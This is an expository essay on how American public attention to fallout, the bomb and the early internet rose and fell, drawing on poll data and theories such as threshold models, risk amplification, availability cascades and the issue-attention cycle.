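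Graham also disputes the usual story that fear of fallout produced the test ban. In surveys from 1958 to 1963, only about 10% to 20% of the public gave fallout as their reason for opposing tests or supporting a treaty. Many regarded fallout as a danger to future generations, but distrust of the Soviet Union mattered more. In the 1956 presidential election, the Democratic candidate, Adlai Stevenson, proposed ending large hydrogen bomb tests and talked a lot about fallout, but did not make clear that the Russians would have to stop too. Most voters who noticed the proposal preferred Eisenhower's position. College graduates, whom Graham uses to represent people who follow politics closely, supported testing more than the general public did until Eisenhower began to change his mind in 1957.

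Graham is more convincing on what the majority wanted than on how testing became a public issue. He acknowledges that fallout started the public debate. It also pushed the administration to commission scientific studies and, in 1959, to take responsibility for radiation safety away from the Atomic Energy Commission. A worried minority may have made the government address testing, while a much larger group that simply wanted a fair agreement made a treaty politically safe to sign. On the eve of the final talks in Moscow, Harris (1963) reported in *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* that more than seven in ten would back an agreement, though some attached conditions such as inspections.

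Nuclear testing stayed low among the public's concerns throughout, though many people expressed interest when asked about it directly. In March 1955, 46% said they took a great deal of interest in the hydrogen bomb tests, more than said so about the United Nations, German rearmament or the crisis over Formosa (now Taiwan). But in four 1959 polls where respondents named the country's most important problem without being given a list, only 1% to 3% mentioned nuclear testing or the danger from atomic explosions.

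### The St Louis baby teeth

In 1958 scientists and other residents of St Louis, Missouri, founded the Greater St Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information. That December it began asking parents to send in their children's milk teeth, along with details such as the date of birth, where the mother had lived during pregnancy and how she had fed the baby. As a milk tooth forms, before birth and in the first months after, it absorbs strontium-90 along with calcium, and it keeps most of the strontium. A tooth that falls out at age seven therefore shows how contaminated the mother's and baby's food was about seven years earlier.

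Children received a badge saying they had given a tooth to science, and the committee eventually collected about 300,000 teeth. Louise Reiss, the survey's director, published the first results in *Science* in November 1961. They showed strontium-90 rising among children born in successive years of the early 1950s. Later analyses found about 50 times as much in children born in 1963 as in those born in 1950.

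The survey measured exposure and could not show that fallout had made any child ill. Scientists disagreed about how much harm such small doses did. But a parent who might skip an article about the stratosphere could hardly ignore a contaminant in her own child's teeth. In the autumn of 1961 a new group, Women Strike for Peace, brought some 50,000 women out to protest in 60 cities, and contaminated milk was one of its main themes. No one knows how much the tooth survey added to public concern, because knowledge of fallout was rising across the country and St Louis parents saw the same magazines and advertisements as everyone else.

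### Why attention fell after 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate approved in September 1963, ended American, Soviet and British tests in the air, under water and in space. The treaty still allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests in the next five years than in the previous five. The American stockpile peaked in the late 1960s, but the Soviet one grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 30,000 in 1980.

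Public attention, however, declined. In January 1964 Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was already writing about Americans' "changed mood". The Student Peace Union, whose earlier conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, drew 25 that spring and disbanded. The number of magazine articles on nuclear weapons fell steeply. This decline was an early example of what the economist Anthony Downs would later call the issue-attention cycle.

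To illustrate the fall, Boyer reports that 64% of Americans listed war, especially nuclear war, as the most urgent national problem in 1959, and 16% did in 1965. The two figures may not be comparable, because his note cites both a book about Americans' hopes and fears and a volume of Gallup polls, so they may come from different questions. People are more likely to mention war when asked about their fears than when asked about national problems. The decline is therefore more credible than its reported size. In 1969, when Gallup let people name two or three problems, 63% mentioned Vietnam and 2% mentioned the danger of nuclear war.

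Boyer considers two popular explanations for this change and finds both incomplete. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton argued that people protect themselves from an unbearable prospect by deadening their feelings about it, which he called "psychic numbing". Others blamed the influence of the Pentagon and weapons manufacturers. Boyer objects that both forces were also present in the 1950s, when protest was growing, so neither can explain a change in 1963.

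He then offers five reasons of his own. Treaties and better relations with Moscow made war seem less likely. Underground tests no longer produced mushroom clouds to show on television or put strontium in milk. Enthusiasm for nuclear power made atomic energy seem more benign. Strategy became a subject for specialists, and the doctrine of deterrence reassured people that neither side would attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Finally, the Vietnam War dominated the news and became the peace movement's main concern, and the student radicals of the New Left had little interest in the older campaign against nuclear weapons.

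Boyer does not rank these reasons, but their timing helps show which could have started the decline. Rabinowitch noticed it more than a year before the major escalation in Vietnam in February 1965. Nuclear power gained momentum only in the mid-1960s, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, gave his best-known public account of deterrence in 1967. All three developments came too late to start the decline, though they probably prolonged it. The treaty and the disappearance of visible tests came early enough to have started it. Vietnam explains the later 1960s well, when SANE's board put nuclear disarmament ninth on an agenda otherwise devoted to the war and related matters, but it cannot explain why the *Bulletin*'s next editor was still complaining of public apathy in December 1975, months after the war had ended.

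Some of the lost interest was reasonable, because fallout from American and Soviet tests had declined and a nuclear war was probably less likely in 1970 than during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the superpowers came close to one. People had not forgotten the bomb, though. When a power failure blacked out the north-eastern United States in November 1965, many assumed that a nuclear war had begun.

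### "The Day After"

Nuclear fear returned around 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and NATO's decision to station new missiles in Europe. In June 1982, as many as a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. The public was therefore already paying attention when ABC broadcast "The Day After", a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, on 20 November 1983. As many as 100 million Americans watched, according to The Conversation. Overpeck (2012) says the broadcast generated weeks of coverage and drew more of the public into the argument over nuclear policy. Some critics came close to calling the film's producers unpatriotic.

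Quick polls after *The Day After* was broadcast found little change in support for President Reagan or his arms policy, and news reports concluded that the film had made little difference. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) challenged that impression in *Fallout From The Day After*. They had surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and surveyed the same people again afterwards. Their questions included how salient nuclear war was to people and whether they thought their own political actions could help prevent it. A film could plausibly change either without changing views on missile deployments, so the polls and the survey need not conflict.

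Interviewing the same people twice is better than comparing two separate samples, but it does not isolate the film's effect, partly because people chose whether to watch. Publicity had also begun by early November, and the first interviews came just after the bombing of the American barracks in Beirut and the invasion of Grenada. If these had already raised people's concern, the survey would understate the effect of the whole episode. In the three days after the broadcast, West Germany's parliament approved the new American missiles and Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva, which could have made the survey overstate the effect instead.

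A change in attitudes soon after a film also does not show that the change will last. Boyer describes a 1970 experiment in which two sociologists at the University of Missouri showed students a documentary about the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The students were more opposed to nuclear war when tested immediately afterwards. Boyer wondered whether they were like drivers who slow down after passing a bad accident and speed up again a few miles later.

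President Reagan saw "The Day After" at an advance screening in October and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". His tone towards Moscow softened over the following months, but he was also learning how seriously Soviet leaders feared an American attack. Historians cannot separate the two influences.

### The dates for fallout and for the bomb

| Stage | Date for fallout |
|---|---|
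| Feasibility | 1945 for fallout near a test, 1953 for the worldwide hazard |
| Awareness | Between March 1954 and April 1957 |
| Expectation | About April 1957 |
| Salience | Not reached; 1% to 3% in 1959 |

For fallout, feasibility means that specialists had recognized the hazard. The expectation date is based on the 52% of respondents who saw a real danger in April 1957, a majority so small that it could be due to sampling error. If the standard were that people expected harm in the present, the answers from November 1961 would rule out the date altogether.

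In 1947, salience was the only stage the bomb itself had not reached. It had reached that stage by late 1962, as part of the fear of war. In two polls at the end of that year, 59% and then 43% named Cuba or the threat of war as their greatest worry. Fear of war had probably passed the 10% cut-off before then, but pollsters seldom separated nuclear war from other kinds. By 1969 the bomb had fallen to 2%, well below the cut-off again.

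Most Americans had heard of fallout within about three years of the Bravo test, or about four years of the secret strontium studies of 1953. That lag is shorter than the one for the atomic bomb, but secrecy explains much less of it. News of the *Lucky Dragon* was public within about two weeks of the test, but three years later a third of Americans had still not heard of fallout.

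## Theories of sudden public attention, 1968 to 1999

American interest in fallout grew after 1954 and faded after 1963. Between 1968 and 1999, researchers in several fields tried to explain why public attention jumps and declines like this. Most of them studied subjects other than new technologies, such as riots, oil spills and a neighbourhood built around a chemical dump. Most of their theories cover only part of the process, such as noticing a danger, persuading a government to act or losing interest.

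### Waiting for other people to react

In 1968 the American psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley reported an experiment in which students filled in questionnaires while smoke poured into the room through a vent. Three-quarters of the 24 students who sat alone reported the smoke, and half of the 24 did so within two minutes of noticing it. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only 38% of the groups. Of the students who each sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, 10% reported it.

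If each of three students independently had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one should have reported it about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). Students who stayed in their seats later explained the smoke as steam or air-conditioning vapour. Latané and Darley concluded that each student had looked to the others for a sign of danger, seen people trying to appear calm, and decided that nothing was wrong.

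Only eight groups of three took part, and spending six minutes in a room with strangers is very different from reading about uranium for several years. Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled decades of similar experiments in 2011 and found that the effect is weaker when a danger is obvious. Still, the students in groups were exposed to the same smoke as the students who sat alone, so a lack of information cannot explain why they were slower. An ambiguous danger may go unreported for a long time, even when everyone can see it, until somebody visibly reacts. The experiment does not show how long the reaction would then last.

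In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the American sociologist Mark Granovetter built a mathematical model of how people's decisions to act depend on how many others have acted. A person's threshold is the number of other people who must act before that person does. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts even if nobody else has, and someone with a threshold of 50 waits until 50 others have. His main example was a riot, which gets safer to join as the crowd grows, but he thought the model would also suit strikes, rumours, new methods of birth control and walking out of a boring lecture.

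Suppose that 100 people are standing in a square, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in, which makes two, enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two people to act, so no one would join in.

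The two crowds are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.50 in the first and 49.51 in the second, a difference too small for any survey to detect. Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would nevertheless describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

The example uses an artificially neat chain, but smoother distributions can behave the same way. If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share who have acted by round t, then the share who have acted by the next round is r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The process stops when a round adds nobody. Granovetter applied this rule to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation, a measure of spread, increased to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six. Above that value, the number jumped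 to nearly 100.

The same equation gives the total number of people who have joined after each round. With a standard deviation of 12, the total stops at about four. With a standard deviation of 13, it goes roughly 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12, 16, 23, 45, 94, and then everyone. After seven rounds, an observer would have seen only about 12 people join and might reasonably have forecast more slow growth, but four rounds later almost the whole crowd had joined.

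Chance also affects whether a crowd riots. Granovetter imagined a large city with the same even spread of thresholds as the first crowd, where crowds of 100 gather at random. In 37% of these crowds, nobody has a threshold of 0, so nothing happens. Another 14% have one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1, so that person acts alone. Just over half of the crowds therefore don't riot, although they come from the same city as the crowds that do.

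If acting means speaking out about a technology or joining a campaign against it, near-identical publics can respond very differently to the same event. Silence after one accident and polls of average concern are therefore both weak evidence of how people will respond to the next accident. The model suits public behaviour better than private opinion, because people can tell a pollster they are worried without waiting for others to do so.

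The threshold model is also hard to use for forecasting, because nobody knows people's thresholds in advance. The basic version assumes that everyone can see what everyone else is doing. When Granovetter's team simulated crowds in which people were influenced more by their friends, the crowd with evenly spread thresholds usually produced one rioter instead of 100. The basic version also doesn't let people drop out. Granovetter noted that departures could set off more departures, in which case attention might collapse as quickly as it grew, but he left most of the mathematics for later.

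### Which dangers cause alarm

Granovetter took people's thresholds as given and did not ask why some dangers frighten more people than others. The American psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed research on that question in *Perception of risk* (1987). He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new each one was and whether those exposed could control it. Two groups of qualities accounted for most of the differences between hazards. Hazards score high on the first, which Slovic called "dread risk", if they seem uncontrollable, deadly, potentially catastrophic and unfair in whom they harm. They score high on the second, "unknown risk", if they are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to do damage. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

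Experts' risk ratings followed the expected number of deaths more closely than the public's did. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of experts ranked it 20th. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* similarly observes that people tend to fear a plane crash more than heart disease, which kills hundreds of thousands more people, but one at a time.

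Slovic also argued that people treat an accident as a signal of what may come next. A train crash that kills many passengers may cause little wider disturbance, because people understand trains and the crash reveals nothing new about them. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause an outcry even if nobody dies, because people take it as a sign of worse to come. If so, the speed of the reaction depends less on how many people an event kills than on what it seems to reveal. Alarm should also fade as a technology becomes familiar, even if it becomes no safer.

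The atomic bomb fits this theory poorly. It was about as dreadful and unfamiliar as a technology could be, but most Americans in 1946 did not admit to worrying about it.

### How alarm spreads

Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to combine this psychology with research on the news media and institutions. They borrowed a metaphor from communications theory, in which an event gives off signals and a series of "stations" pass them on. The stations include scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends. Each one picks up only some of the signals, interprets them and sends out a new message. People then respond, for instance by protesting or refusing to buy a house nearby, and their responses have further effects that can reach other companies and technologies.

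The group illustrated this with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. They thought the radioactivity released was unlikely to kill anyone. But the accident devastated the plant's owner, led to stricter regulation, reduced the use of reactors worldwide and increased public opposition to nuclear power. It may also have made people more worried about chemical plants and genetic engineering. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, wrote that events involving low-level radiation are especially likely to cause strong public concern even when experts consider them minor.

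Stations can also weaken a signal. Kasperson and colleagues gave the examples of driving without a seat belt and of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, both serious dangers that interested the public very little. Experts, as well as journalists, can weaken a signal. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assessed the pesticide ethylene dibromide amid intense worry about contaminated food and water. The agency concentrated on those two sources, although it knew that leaded petrol was another significant one, so the public heard about the risk from food and water but not from the air. The wartime silence about uranium was a far more deliberate case.

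Experiments support one part of the framework. Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave volunteers balanced information and had them pass it along a chain, each writing a message for the next. The messages grew more negative as they travelled, especially on subjects that people dread, and showing volunteers the original information again did not correct the bias. Real news also passes through people whose job is to check it, so the effect could be smaller outside the laboratory.

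The framework is weak as a forecasting tool because it can explain either outcry or indifference after the fact. Kasperson and colleagues called it "fledgling" and left open whether it would predict particular reactions. It does not specify how quickly attention rises. It is more definite about what happens as attention fades, since impressions of a technology, stricter rules and higher insurance costs can remain after news coverage stops.

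In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a more specific mechanism, the availability cascade, in which a claim can become more plausible just because more people are repeating it. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, a mental shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic, and repetition makes examples easier to recall. Some people join in because they know little about the subject and reasonably treat other people's beliefs as evidence. Others privately doubt the claim but repeat it, or stay quiet, to keep other people's approval. Kuran and Sunstein called activists who try to start these cascades "availability entrepreneurs".

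Their main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. A chemical company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of waste and then sold it to the local school board for one dollar. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements, and in early 1978 the EPA judged that they were not a threat. That June a resident named Lois Gibbs read frightening stories in the local paper and began going door to door with a petition. By the end of August the state had declared a health emergency and agreed to move 239 families.

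Gibbs worked hard to keep Love Canal in the news, once taking a child's coffin and an adult's coffin to the state capitol. People who questioned the evidence risked accusations of joining a cover-up. In May 1980 *The New York Times* reported on its front page a study that had found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Scientists later discredited the study. That same month, residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. By the end of the year Congress had passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion to clean up waste sites.

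Kuran and Sunstein argued that nobody had shown the site to be a significant risk, citing several later studies that found no unusual health problems among residents. Their reading of those studies is reasonable, although research on a neighbourhood of about a thousand families could miss a modest increase in a rare disease.

The national law came about two and a half years after Gibbs's petition, which was fast given that the waste had been in the ground since the 1940s. Kuran and Sunstein thought the resulting beliefs could last indefinitely, because repetition sustains them and doubters stay silent. In 1987 Americans still ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems. This shows that they were still concerned, but not that the issue was still salient, because they were comparing waste sites with acid rain and pesticides, not with unemployment or war.

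A cascade can also spread a true belief, and Kuran and Sunstein accepted that campaigns like Gibbs's sometimes draw attention to real problems that everyone has neglected. Fast-growing alarm is therefore poor evidence of whether a danger is real. All three of their detailed cases are alarms they considered exaggerated, so readers can't tell from the article how often cascades mislead people.

### When attention changes policy

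Public alarm does not determine how a government responds. In the late 1970s the American political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington about health and transport policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three largely independent "streams". In the problem stream, people notice that something is wrong, perhaps because of a disaster or a worsening statistic. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often years before any politician wants them. The political stream consists of elections, changes in the national mood and pressure from interest groups. A "policy window" opens when the three streams come together, and somebody then has to attach a proposal to the problem before the window closes.

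Kingdon thought policy windows seldom stay open for long, because officials may feel they have dealt with the problem, or may try, fail and move on. How quickly a new law passes therefore depends a good deal on what specialists have already prepared. Love Canal fits this well, because the EPA was already drafting a law on abandoned waste before the 1978 headlines.

Crises mattered more in transport policy than in health policy, according to Kingdon's interviews, perhaps because a plane crash kills many people in one place and most diseases do not. But Kingdon doubted that crises usually put a subject on the agenda by themselves. More often they strengthened a concern that people in government already had.

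Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, studied such crises more systematically. *After Disaster* (1997) compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States, and Birkland developed its argument in an article the following year. He defined a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that either does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm. Its damage is concentrated in one area or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. The last condition matters because officials and established interests usually hear of a problem first and can play it down. After a sudden disaster they lose this advantage, which gives their critics an opportunity.

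Birkland followed news coverage and congressional attention after these events. The results depended heavily on who was organized before the event.

| Hazard | Who was ready to use an event | What tended to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes | Hardly anyone outside the damaged area | Debate about relief, little about preventing damage next time |
| Earthquakes | Seismologists and engineers | Debate about research and safer buildings |
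| Oil spills | Environmental groups, opposed by industry | New law after the largest spill |
| Nuclear accidents | Strong groups for and against nuclear power | More argument, with fewer concrete results in Congress |

Hurricanes did enormous damage, but no national group used them to argue for safer building on the coast. Members of Congress from the affected states wanted relief money, and once it arrived they had little reason to keep discussing hurricanes. A small group of earthquake professionals, however, had helped to win a federal research programme in 1977. When another earthquake struck, they could explain what had failed and what they wanted done.

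In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Environmental groups had demands ready, and Congress, which had been deadlocked over oil spill legislation for 14 years, passed a law in August 1990. Groups were also already organized when the Three Mile Island accident happened, but they were on both sides of an already bitter dispute, and each side could interpret the accident to suit its case. Kasperson and colleagues counted much larger effects from Three Mile Island because they included regulators, investors and public opinion as well as Congress.

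These hazards also differed in how visible their damage was and how much political conflict had come before. Television could show oil-covered sea otters but not the radiation from Three Mile Island. With only four types of hazard, Birkland could not cleanly separate the effects of organized groups, visible damage and earlier conflict. The hurricanes are his best evidence that visible damage isn't enough, since few events produce more dramatic pictures.

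The main criticism of this research is that it can be circular. People often call an event "focusing" only after it has changed something. By that definition every focusing event brings change, so the term can't explain why change happens. A historian who starts from successful laws and looks for the disaster behind each one will find many, but will overlook similar disasters that produced no law.

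Birkland defined "potential" focusing events as sudden, rare and harmful, so a researcher can identify them without knowing what happened afterwards, and then record which of them changed the agenda. Many hurricanes led only to relief payments, which counts against any simple claim that disasters cause reform. In a later review, *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, Birkland and Schwaeble (2019) account for such failures by saying that focusing events work differently at different times and in different fields of policy. This is more accurate than the simple claim but harder to disprove, unless researchers specify beforehand which conditions matter. Birkland's comparison suggests that one such condition is whether an organized group already has a proposal, which researchers could check before an event.

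The definition also fits slow dangers badly, such as an epidemic that builds over months and has no single sudden moment. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), including Birkland, revised the concept to cover long-lasting crises.

### Why attention fades

The American economist Anthony Downs introduced the issue-attention cycle in a 1972 essay on the environment, which *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) quotes at length. The cycle has five stages. At first, a problem alarms some experts but gets little public attention. Then one or more dramatic events alarm the public, but people are confident that society can solve the problem quickly. Next, they realize how much people would have to sacrifice for a solution, often because millions benefit from whatever causes the problem, as drivers do with smog. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, others find the subject too threatening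 to think about, and others get bored. By this time, a newer problem is usually competing for their attention. In the last stage, the old problem occasionally regains some interest.

Downs expected attention to rise suddenly and fall gradually, but he gave no durations. He also did not think that every problem goes through the cycle. The problems that go through it usually harm a minority much more than everyone else, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. For instance, television showed the American riots of the 1960s every night, and public interest in their causes dropped sharply once the riots stopped.

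The decline of interest in fallout after 1963 fits only part of this theory. The subject had certainly become less exciting, but the decline probably began because of the test ban, not because people were discouraged by the cost of a solution.

Downs also believed that a problem is usually at its worst before the public discovers it, and has often eased by the time people become alarmed. That may have been true of two of his examples, poverty and malnutrition in America. It is less likely to be true of a technology that is still becoming more powerful.

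Downs based his theory on his own observations rather than on systematic data. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested part of it by counting how often the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an agency or office. It found 2,071 cases between March 1933 and July 1982. In almost every policy area, these changes had a clear peak. Two-thirds of the changes to environmental organizations came in the 1970s, and 61% of those to defence organizations came in the 1940s.

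Activity fell after a peak but usually stayed above its starting level. In five policy areas, it was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. This supports Downs's view that old problems get more attention than undiscovered ones, partly because the agencies and programmes that governments set up when public interest peaks tend to survive.

The 66% figure is probably too high. The data for the 1930s cover less than seven years, while those for the 1970s run to mid-1982, which makes later activity look greater. Peters and Hogwood also included education among the five areas, although it peaked in the 1970s in their own table, which has no later decade to compare. They left out housing, which peaked in the 1940s and was about as active per decade afterwards as in the shortened 1930s. Creating or reorganizing an office is also only an indirect sign of attention, because officials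 can rearrange departments when the public has no interest.

Peters and Hogwood's comparison with opinion polls is more useful for judging how long governments have to act. Organizational activity peaked either when public concern was highest or immediately afterwards. Concern may therefore have to last only until a government sets up an institution, which can then continue the work with much less public support. However, Peters and Hogwood grouped their organizational data by decade, so "immediately afterwards" could mean several years later.

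## The internet: recognition through use, 1988 to 2018

Many Americans first heard of the internet from the news, but they found out what it could do mainly by using it. Through use, they learned about its benefits long before they learned much about its harms. By contrast, they had learned of the atomic bomb from a government announcement, and of fallout from news about a fishing boat.

### A worm that few people could notice

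On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program written by Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell University, began copying itself across the internet. The internet then connected about 60,000 computers, almost all in universities, laboratories and government offices. The program, now called the Morris worm, guessed passwords and exploited software flaws to enter a computer, and kept re-entering it until the machine was too busy running copies to do anything else. The audit office of the US Congress, GAO (1989), reported that the worm had reached up to 6,000 computers within hours and that university experts had removed it from most sites within two days. The worm did no permanent damage, but GAO thought that a few changes to it could have caused widespread damage or exposed private information.

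The worm was sudden and rare, and it showed that greater harm was possible, so it had most of the features of what Birkland calls a potential focusing event. Specialists and officials responded, for instance by setting up emergency response centres. But the internet had only about half a million users. Even if all of them had been American adults, they would have made up less than 0.3% of the country's adult population.

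Everyone else needed an explanation of what had been attacked. Gellman (1988), in *The Computer Heard ‘Round the Nation*, explained it on the front page of *The Washington Post* by describing scientists who swapped recipes and argued about bagels by computer. According to Control Engineering's *Throwback Attack*, *The New York Times* had never mentioned "the internet" before its report on the worm. The security researcher Steven Bellovin says in Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20* that most people first heard the word then. This is unlikely to be true of the general public, because more than four in ten Americans still did not know the word in 1995, although some may have heard it in 1988 and forgotten it.

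Specialists also learned less from the worm than they might have. Fifteen years later, Spafford complained in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* that programmers were still making the kind of mistake that had let the worm in.

### Mosaic, Netscape and the first polls

Many people who owned computers did not foresee how useful a network would be. In 1983 the polling firm Louis Harris found that 10% of American adults had a home computer and that 14% of those, or 1.4% of all adults, used it to send and receive information by telephone line. According to Pew Research Center, 45% of the owners thought exchanging messages by computer would not be very useful to them.

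In 1989, the British computer scientist Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web, a system of linked pages that runs on the internet. It became much easier to use in 1993, when a team at the University of Illinois released Mosaic, a free browser that showed pictures alongside text. The first version, released in April, ran on the Unix machines common in universities, and versions for Windows and Macintosh followed in December. People were then downloading more than 5,000 copies a month, according to NCSA, the centre that developed Mosaic. Mosaic later gained 70,000 new users a month, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau.

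In April 1994, most of the public had not yet heard of the "Information Superhighway", a popular name for the coming network. *Five facts about what people think about the 'Information Superhighway'* reports that 34% of the 1,255 adults in a Harris poll that month had seen, heard or read about it. Only 11% of those said they understood it "quite well".

The best early baseline comes from the Times Mirror Center for the People and the Press, which later became the Pew Research Center. Its interviewers telephoned 3,603 adults between 25 May and 22 June 1995 and asked whether they had heard of the internet and, if so, what it was. *Technology and On-Line Use 1995 Topline* (1995) gives the answers:

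| Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| A computer network | 23% |
| The "information superhighway" | 11% |
| Something vague about computers | 21% |
| Incorrect | 3% |
| Not sure or never heard of it | 42% |

By June 1995, 58% of Americans surveyed had heard of the internet, but only about a third could give a reasonably definite description of it. Pew's 2014 retrospective says the other 42% had never heard of it, but the original category also included people who were unsure. Poynter (2015) reports historian W. Joseph Campbell's claim that almost everybody in America had heard of the internet in 1995. That was wrong in June, though it may have become true by December.

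The survey's other famous result, that 14% of adults were online, counted anyone who had ever connected to another computer, even through a local bulletin board or a closed commercial service such as Prodigy. In *Technology in the American Household* (1995), the Times Mirror Center reported that just 3% had ever used the Web. That September, the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1995) summarized a survey for the publisher O'Reilly that put only 3.7% of adults online. Those who were online didn't yet depend on it much. Only 32% said they would miss it a lot, while 63% of home computer users said the same of their computers.

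On 9 August 1995 Netscape, a young company that made the leading browser and had never earned a profit, went public at $28 a share. Trading opened at $71 and closed at $58.25, according to a second Poynter article (2015). *Netscape IPO 20-year anniversary* (Lashinsky, 2015) calls this the first event that showed people outside Silicon Valley how big the internet could be. The offering probably did more to change expectations about the internet than to spread awareness of it, because most adults had already heard of the internet. People can also follow a share price without understanding the product.

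### The diffusion curve

The American sociologist Everett Rogers studied how farmers, doctors and others took up new practices, and described the general pattern in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). Typically a few adventurous people adopt a new practice early, then the majority follows, then a cautious remainder, so the total share of adopters over time forms an S-shaped curve. Rogers argued that the media are good at making people aware of an innovation, but most people decide whether to adopt it after hearing from someone they know who has tried it. The internet suited this process because people could try it at work or at a friend's house, much as they later tried chatbots.

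The usual formula for an S-shaped curve is the logistic function:

F(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

F(t) is the share of people who have adopted by year t, K is the ceiling the share approaches, r sets how fast the share grows, and m is the year the share reaches half of K. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to persuade others, and slow at the end because few people are left to persuade.

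In the formula, the ratio of users to people who have yet to join, F/(K − F), grows by the same percentage every year. Pew Research Center found 14% of American adults online in 1995 and 87% in 2014. Assuming a ceiling of 90%, the ratio was 14/76, or 0.18, in 1995 and 87/3, or 29, in 2014. It therefore grew about 157-fold in 19 years, or roughly 31% a year, which makes r about 0.27. At that rate, the ratio reaches 1, the halfway point, about 6.4 years after 1995, in 2001.

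The other polls show that this fit is rough. The curve gives 17% for 1996 and 37% for 2000, but Pew Research Center found about 22% online in 1996, and about half of adults were online by 2000. Adoption was faster than the curve in the 1990s and slower afterwards, probably because many of the last people to join were old, poor or both, and some did not want the internet at all. The halfway point also depends heavily on the assumed ceiling, and moves to 2004 if the ceiling is 100%.

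Forecasting with the curve was harder still. Someone in 1996 who guessed the 90% ceiling and had only the 14% and 22% figures would have predicted 68% for 2000 if the two measurements were a year apart, and 49% if 18 months apart. The S-shape describes the spread of the internet well in hindsight, but people could not have predicted from early polls how soon the steep part would come.

### Insiders who disagreed

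Experts gave the public conflicting forecasts. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had tracked down a hacker and been online for two decades, published "The Internet? Bah!" in *Newsweek* on 27 February 1995 (reprinted in The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995*). He mocked the prediction by Nicholas Negroponte, director of the MIT Media Lab, that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet. Amazon began selling books online within months. Stoll also complained that without editors the network was a "wasteland of unfiltered data".

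Stoll described the internet of 1995 fairly accurately. The Times Mirror Center found that only 8% of online users had bought anything online in the past month, and that only 4% of Americans got news online at least weekly. But he wrongly assumed that the faults he saw would last. Some of his worries, such as isolation and unreliable information, now look better founded than they did when people passed his article around as a joke.

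Some enthusiasts were also badly wrong. One forecast in Elon University's records predicted that the United States would have 96.9 million users of networked services by October 1995. That was about four times the 25 million online users that the Times Mirror Center had found in June of that year. A reader in early 1995 had no easy way to tell which expert to believe. Most people lost little by waiting, since they could go online later if the enthusiasts proved right.

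### The "Cyberporn" cover

The cover of *Time* for 3 July 1995 showed a shocked child at a keyboard with the word "Cyberporn". The story relied on a study by Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University, which the *Georgetown Law Journal* was about to publish. According to *Census and Property*, *Time* reported that 83.5% of digitized images on Usenet, a set of online discussion forums, were pornographic. A more reasonable estimate was that pornography made up about 0.5% of all internet communications. The 83.5% figure covered only images on Usenet, but many readers probably took it to describe the whole internet.

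Mike Godwin, a lawyer for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an online civil liberties group, pointed out that most of Rimm's data came from 68 adult bulletin boards. He compared relying on them to judging all printed matter by the adult bookshops of Times Square. EFF's *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes* adds that Donna Hoffman, a professor at Vanderbilt University, had raised serious doubts before publication and that *Time* did not mention them. In *Finding Marty Rimm*, Elmer-DeWitt (2015) calls the cover story by far the worst he ever wrote and admits that he sensed the problem at the time but feared losing his place on the cover.

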